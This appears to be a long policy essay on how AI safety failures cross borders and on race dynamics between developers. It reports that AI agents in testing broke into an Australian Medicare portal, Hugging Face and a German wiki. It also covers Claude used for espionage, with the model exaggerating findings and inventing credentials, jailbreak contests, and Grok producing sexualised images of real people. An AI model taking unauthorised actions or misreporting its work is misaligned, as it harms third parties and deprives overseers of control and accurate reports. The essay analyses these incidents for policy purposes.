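In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in one older contest organised by Gray Swan and hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. At least one attack succeeded against every model in every category. Gray Swan's ranking puts Mistral's Pixtral Large near the bottom, with 6.23% of attacks succeeding, between two of Meta's open-weight Llama models at 6.49% and 5.89%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic, at 2.41%.

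In that contest, Mistral's model behaved about as well as open-weight American models of the time. But this is a single model from late 2024, and Mistral's newer models may be better or worse. The poor benchmark scores the Index recorded for Mistral in 2026 are more recent, but they also cover only one company.

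## How a failure in one country reaches others

There are now several documented cases of AI safety failures in one country affecting others. They arose in four ways: through a service used worldwide, an agent acting over the internet, deliberate misuse by foreigners, and the release of open weights. Such cases are needed to support the claim that failures spread across borders, because poor benchmark results are not evidence that anyone abroad has been hurt.

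### A service used worldwide

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok was built into X, so people could do this almost anywhere X was available, and the victims could be anyone whose photograph was online.

Several governments responded within weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission did the same on 26 January. In mid-January X said that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access.

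None of these governments needed a treaty, because X wanted to keep operating in their countries. But when a country blocks people from making these images, the block applies only to users in that country. An Indonesian block does little for a woman in Jakarta if a user elsewhere can still make a picture of her and post it.

### The Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

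OpenAI was using the agent, a model that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicine. This was an internal test without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

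The dates below come mainly from government emails released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty on OpenAI to notify Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | None, and OpenAI hadn't yet noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | None; OpenAI can choose whether and when to tell anyone |
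| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | None; the notice is voluntary |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | None to tell either of them directly |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | Still none |

At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. California and the European Union require incident reports, but these go to their own authorities, not Australia's. Australia's existing data-breach scheme requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach, but Services Australia didn't know about this one,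 and there was no sign that it had lost any such information.

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). At the hearing, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information.

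A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. The company found it only because it was searching old test and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

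It also matters who receives the warning. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early that month and heard nothing about the incident. Kwon said Altman didn't know at the time, although others at the company did. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in late September wouldn't have helped, since Australia isn't part of it.

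On 10 November the Australian government said it would create an AI safety regulator able to penalise companies that don't report cyber incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the legislation is expected to reach parliament in 2027. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, but the review recommended only that it "consider" a mandatory, time-bound reporting system, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. A parliamentary committee has since called for clear reporting deadlines, but its recommendations don't change the law, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the committee's report.

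### Other tests that reached outsiders

The Medicare breach was one of many. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its models took actions that their users hadn't intended.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Both companies are American, so the harm didn't clearly cross borders, though developers worldwide use Hugging Face to share models.

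OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that two independent researchers searching the open web found two months of this activity that OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment.

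Unlike the Australian portal, the wiki was in a place where the law may have required a report. OpenAI sent one to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but wouldn't say when (Fortune, 2026). The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's deadline. Even when a company has to tell a regulator, the owner of the affected website may not hear about it.

Anthropic has had similar failures. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began a long investigation of its own and told the Sydney hearing that it had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

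### Misuse by foreign actors

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. It said that over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

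Attackers in China have used Claude even though it isn't sold there, so refusing to serve a country doesn't stop its determined attackers from using a model. Market rules in the victims' countries would do even less to stop them.

It's harder to say how much difference Claude made. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, which would let a small team attack many more targets at once. But the company said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up credentials. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. The case is good evidence that foreign actors misuse American models, but weaker evidence that the victims would have been safe without Claude.

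### Open weights can't be recalled

Anthropic could ban the spies because Claude runs on servers it controls. The company could also see how they were using the model and work out whom to warn. A developer that releases open weights gives up these options, because users can run the model offline, where the developer can't monitor them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer model, but the old one still works for everyone who has it.

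In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

The case demonstrates that a licence has little force once the file is in another country. Nobody has shown that this tool injured anyone, and the model was weak by today's standards. The consequences would be more serious with a newer model such as GLM-5.2, which in CAISI's tests never refused to write exploits when the request didn't sound malicious. Even if Z.ai makes its next release stricter, it can't change the copies already on other people's computers.

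### When a protective measure crosses borders

The US order that suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 also covered the less restricted Mythos 5 and barred all foreign nationals from both models. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) says the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

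The US government didn't explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak that could let users of Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it didn't think justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

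If the danger was serious, one government removed it for the whole world almost immediately, without negotiating with anyone. This is some of the best evidence that the country where a developer is based can act alone to stop a cross-border risk, at least while the model is closed. If Anthropic was right that the problem was minor, customers in many countries lost a product over a dispute in which their governments had no say.

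The suspension also affected organisations that wanted to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme through which about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to the earlier Mythos model. The earlier model stayed available, but the order delayed the upgrade.

Other governments can't count on Washington to use this power for their benefit. The order cited American national security, and Washington could also keep a useful model from allies or leave a model online when it mostly endangers foreigners. Stanciuc (2026) called the order a reversal in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, and LBC notes that earlier US export controls had focused on chips and other tools behind AI, not on access to models. A foreign company that worries about being cut off has good reason to prefer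 open weights, because no government can switch off a copy on the company's own computers, though this also makes a dangerous open model hard to contain.

### Why most of the known cases are American

xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, and the last two have the best grades in the AI Safety Index. At first sight this is awkward for the Index, and for anyone who thinks weak safety is mainly a Chinese or European problem.

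Capability is part of the explanation. An agent needs hacking skill to break into a website, and the leading American models were well ahead of China's Kimi K3 in the joint British and American tests. But Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so less capable models might be able to do something similar.

The scale of use probably matters more. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce ten break-ins. A smaller developer with the same failure rate might have none. Popular products also attract more misuse, as xAI found when it put an image editor inside a social network.

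The number of known incidents also depends on what companies disclose, especially for agents. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search for past incidents. Companies that don't search will find fewer incidents, and those that do may not disclose what they find. Chinese developers publish very few safety results for their models, so the lack of known Chinese incidents is only weak evidence that there have been none. Some American cases came to light without company disclosure, though, because outsiders found the activity on the German wiki and the Grok images were public.

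Weaker safety is the remaining explanation, and the others don't rule it out. OpenAI gave an agent internet access without its usual safeguards and took almost two months to notice what the agent had done on a foreign government's website. This is a serious safety gap at the company with the second-best grade. The Index's grades may not reflect this gap because the breach came after the cut-off for evidence and the grades depend largely on company documents. Also, a good framework for deciding whether to release a model doesn't necessarily keep an unreleased model under control.

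The incidents therefore support the claim that safety failures spill across borders, but they don't support a ranking of regions. Comparing how often developers fail would require the number of incidents per run or per user from companies that had all searched their records equally thoroughly, and no such figures exist.

### How much national law can handle

Someone could accept all of these cases and still think most harm from AI so far has been local. A family whose child gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, for example, can sue in its own country. Even the Medicare breach did little direct damage. Marles called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the government already had a safer replacement for the old portal. On this view, Australia mainly needs better-protected websites and a reporting law, neither of which requires other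 countries' agreement.

Better defences work against any intruder, whichever country the model comes from. Australia also has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, since both want computing power from large data centres awaiting clearance there. A national reporting law could make them disclose what they know. The Grok case shows that companies sometimes change a product quickly when regulators object.

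But these remedies depend on the company wanting something from the country. Australia can withhold access to a large market and sites for data centres, but a small, poor country may have little to withhold. The remedies also work best for products. The agent that opened the Medicare files was an unreleased model in an American company's internal test, so a rule about what OpenAI may sell in Australia wouldn't have covered it. Criminal law hasn't achieved more so far. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't started a criminal investigation.

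The limited damage so far is also weak evidence that future incidents will be as mild. The agent was looking for statistics and happened to find a portal without patient records. Albanese acknowledged that a similar incident elsewhere could have more serious implications.

The parliamentary committee proposes giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies that build frontier models, including to what happens inside their laboratories. For companies that train their models outside Australia, it suggests meeting this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia can write the requirement into its own law, but it would need institutes in other countries, especially the United States, to do much of the checking.

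## Why caution by one company or country may not be enough

Australia's protection depends partly on how careful AI developers in other countries are. Economists call this kind of protection a public good because everyone benefits from it, including people who contribute nothing. This gives each beneficiary a reason to leave the funding to others, so AI safety may be underfunded by default, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes. How serious the problem is depends on how the separate efforts combine.

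### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the result of a group's efforts doesn't always depend on their sum. Under a best-shot rule it depends only on the largest contribution, and under a weakest-link rule only on the smallest. The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to problems between countries. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but smallpox threatened the whole world until the last country with outbreaks eliminated it.

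Safety research is close to a best-shot good, meaning that the best single effort determines how much everyone benefits. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some safety advances give a company little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

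Break-ins by badly supervised AI agents seem to depend more on companies' combined effort, since each company whose agents commit fewer break-ins lowers the total. Open-weight release is the clearest case where safety depends on the least careful company. If five companies have a model that can help someone make a pathogen and one of them posts the weights online, the other four can no longer keep that ability away from anyone.

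Loss of control is harder to classify. It's a weakest-link problem if a single escaped system could cause a catastrophe. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. If he's right, the strongest defender can partly make up for the weakest developer's failure. That depends on whether defenders can act faster than the damage spreads, which may be possible with a computer worm but not with a pathogen.

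In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution counts, and most under the best-shot rule, where the largest does. This makes sense because someone who slacks under the weakest-link rule lowers their own protection too. So a shared danger alone doesn't explain why a developer would be careless. The developer must also have something to gain from carelessness, such as getting ahead.

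### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers have a 1%, 2% and 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, which leaves about a 7.8% chance that at least one of them does.

| What changes | Joint yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% |
| The safest developer halves its risk, to 0.5% | 7.4% |
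| The safest developer removes its risk entirely | 6.9% |
| The riskiest developer goes from 5% to 4% | 6.9% |
| The riskiest developer halves its risk, to 2.5% | 5.4% |
| The safest halves its risk, and the riskiest speeds up and goes to 6% | 8.3% |
| The safest halves its risk, and the riskiest copies it and goes to 4% | 6.4% |

Even if the safest developer became perfectly safe, most of the danger would remain. If the first two developers were in the same country and it shut both down, its people would still face a 5% risk from the third.

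Taking one percentage point off the safest developer's risk helps about as much as taking one off the riskiest's, because small independent risks nearly add up. So this isn't quite a weakest-link problem. The riskiest developer still matters more, because it has more risk to remove and probably hasn't yet taken the easiest precautions.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all the developers use the same flawed training method, they may fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the two safer developers would fail only in years when the riskiest one did. The joint risk would then be 5%, determined entirely by the weakest link, the riskiest developer. More care by the safest developer would not reduce it, but halving the riskiest developer's risk would halve it.

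The example also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If the safest developer has the most capable model, and that model's failure would do ten times as much damage as a failure of either of the others, that developer accounts for more of the expected harm than the other two combined, and its extra caution is the most valuable.

The last two rows also drop the assumption that rivals carry on as before. Depending on how rivals respond, one developer's caution can backfire or do several times as much good as its direct effect alone.

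### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to work out that response. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

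A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Below that maximum, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level.

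If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and only its lead over the second team, *Δ*, limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the payoff it loses when a rival succeeds. The two options are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the second team will want to overtake if the leader is any more careful than that.

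The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a case with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both make the race more dangerous here, with some exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

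The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, developers release one AI model after another, several of them make money at once, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before any developer had won.

### How later work revises it

In the original model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, allows it to be much worse. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, even a guaranteed win has a negative expected value for a state that thinks a catastrophe would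 be more than about six times as bad as winning would be good.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony**: both states pause because each fears catastrophe enough.
- **Preemption**: both race, most often when they are nearly level. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, falls under this heading.
- **Trust**: both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that it will pause alone.
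- **Subversion**: the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

Caution by one country is enough only in the first of these, where countries hardly need an agreement. In Trust, diplomacy could determine whether countries hold back, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rational, well-informed states are already in this game. If superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify a race, the race also risks war between great powers and a loss of control, so mutual restraint serves both sides better. The weak point is the assumption that states are well informed, because which game they are playing depends on what their governments believe about the danger.

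Fear of catastrophe can also make a competitor race harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) looks at a competitor that thinks it is safer than its rival. If it gives itself a 95% chance of building the system safely and its rival 85%, then by its own estimate, getting there first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That gives it an extra reason to race, which grows stronger the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the states in their model can hope that both will pause. A developer that sees no prospect of a mutual pause compares only leading with following. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, even though they cannot both be right.

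Later work has also qualified the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible. In a one-off race, a team that knows its rival is close will cut corners, but in a long race, a firm that wants to slow down only as long as its rival does needs to see how fast the rival is moving. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy could hinder trust.

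In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, even when they faced substantial risk themselves. Their general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their choices once the analysis accounted for their position and the history of play. A laboratory game is very different from a company with lawyers and a board, but the result suggests that replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one may change less than people hope.

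### What became of the promises to pause

In the race model, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is. Companies' pledges to pause have also become more dependent on their competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some of them cited what the Institute calls "competitor-contingent conditions".

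Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is close to what the race model's formula describes.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

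OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a rival's release is public. A company's lead is partly a matter of its own judgement, so one that wants to carry on can always conclude that its lead is too small. These clauses fit the race theory, but a company that just wanted to avoid losing sales would write them too.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but they didn't promise to slow down themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow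 AI* quotes the reasoning of Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more tentative. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step, which makes a company easier to check but doesn't by itself slow development.

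Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an unreleased model.

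Even companies that want to slow down together may need a government's help. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause, but only if its closest rivals verifiably do the same. Antitrust law, however, is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less, and Lawfare's contributor argues that uncertainty about this law already discourages AI laboratories from cooperating on safety.

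Some companies have nevertheless acted alone. Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack. In his second essay, in late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is too slow. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also bars its use in research on successor models for 14 days, except for safety work.

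Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the strictest reading of the race model, a company this close to its rivals shouldn't volunteer for such a delay, so the delay counts against that reading. It's too early to say whether it has hurt Anthropic or whether anyone will copy it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before the announcement, so those releases aren't evidence of how rivals respond.

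### Can one country or company afford to be careful?

In the race model, a leader's safety level rises with its lead, so a leader with a comfortable margin can also be careful. The United States has a larger lead over its rivals than any American company has over its own. Amodei puts American frontier laboratories at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that this is enough for reasonable precautions. Other estimates of the lead are about half a year. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei and thinks the lead is larger than he says.

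Some precautions would use up a lead faster than others. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If each wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers never waited, a lead of six to nine months would be gone after two or three generations of models. The actual loss should be smaller, because other work could continue during the wait. Still, a lead allows only a limited amount of caution, so a country that wants to be careful indefinitely must either keep renewing its lead or persuade the others to be careful too.

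National law would at least solve the problem between American companies, because none would lose ground to another if all faced the same delay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulating every US frontier company also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A government can also bind foreign companies that want access to its market, as the European Union does, though EU rules cover little of what those companies do in their laboratories abroad.

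The magazine objects that such rules would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply and newcomers can't. Anthropic's June proposal would partly avoid this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, but only until about the time it became a serious rival.

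Safety might also help a company compete. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy safe practices to win employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on access for evaluators is a public example, although thezvi reports that neither company has yet given evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies can most easily match practices that require little sacrifice, so whether they copied Anthropic's six-week delay would be a much better test than whether they gave an evaluator a desk. According to thezvi, a company also has to stay near the front to lead by example, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

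Many in government disagree that slowing down is the cautious choice. According to The Next Web, President Trump's administration has argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, attributes to Trump the view that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a full pause, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States talks to China.

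American restraint could raise the total risk if a less careful developer took the lead as a result, as in the table row where the riskiest developer speeds up. But Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". The New Indian Express also points out that winner-takes-all talk makes agreement harder, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a larger prize for winning leaves less room for a pause.

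The argument for staying ahead also holds only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. The Trump administration's testing standards and its accord with the companies are voluntary, and Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to use part of the lead to slow down.

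## Summits, company pledges and joint testing

A developer that fears being overtaken can take more care if it has reason to think its rivals are doing the same. Since 2023, governments, companies and scientists have tried to provide that reassurance through voluntary measures.

| Mechanism | What participants put in | What comes out | If someone doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | Signatures of leaders and ministers | Declarations | No penalty, and any country can decline to sign |
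| Seoul company pledges | A promise to publish and follow a safety framework | Published frameworks | Bad publicity |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Staff, test tools, language skills | Joint tests and guidance on methods | No penalty; members choose which exercises to join |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nominated experts and their time | A review of the evidence | Nobody has promised anything |
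| Scientists' dialogues | Participants' reputations | Joint statements | Nobody has promised anything on a developer's behalf |

Countries and companies that would refuse a binding rule may still accept one of these arrangements, so the weakness shown in the last column is part of their appeal. Their value depends on whether any developer behaved differently afterward.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

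Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Total Telecom, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the signatories agreed that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and threats to cybersecurity.

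At Bletchley, four major developers also made a promise that outsiders could check: they agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to do so by late April 2024. Access later improved. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its American counterpart, CAISI, reached agreements with both companies in 2024. Tabassi and colleagues add that CAISI announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

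This is probably the clearest change in developers' conduct that the summits helped bring about, because Britain and the United States both announced their institutes around the time of Bletchley. But CAISI's five agreements don't include Mistral or any Chinese developer, and an agreement to test a model doesn't let the testers stop its release. The presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access before release, but Tabassi and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention testing.

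The next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, was more ambitious about safety and had fewer signatories. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed the main text, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, set out to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the severe risks they had in mind included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

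One of the largest gaps in the companies' frameworks is that they seldom contain numbers. Agreed thresholds would have filled it, but the Paris summit of February 2025 produced none. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States declined, partly because it disliked the direction of the talks on regulation, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

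Both superpowers signed again at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian government information portal, counts 91, perhaps because some joined late. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes the declaration's seven themes as ranging from wider access to AI resources to economic growth, science and skills. One theme is secure and trusted systems. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. TIME thought the event, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and noted that China was all but absent despite endorsing the text.

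The number of signatories thus roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the safety content shrank. This partly reflects who joined. Most of the new signatories have no frontier developer, and their most pressing question is often whether they will get to use the technology at all. Organizers who want ninety signatures have to offer those governments something they want. When the United Nations consulted on its own AI dialogue in 2026, governments were the only group to rank building up capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tabassi and colleagues.

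Switzerland has offered to host the next summit in the series, in Geneva in 2027. Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers have each sought support from other countries for their own programmes. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed China's agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

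### What sixteen companies promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets out what each company would do:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
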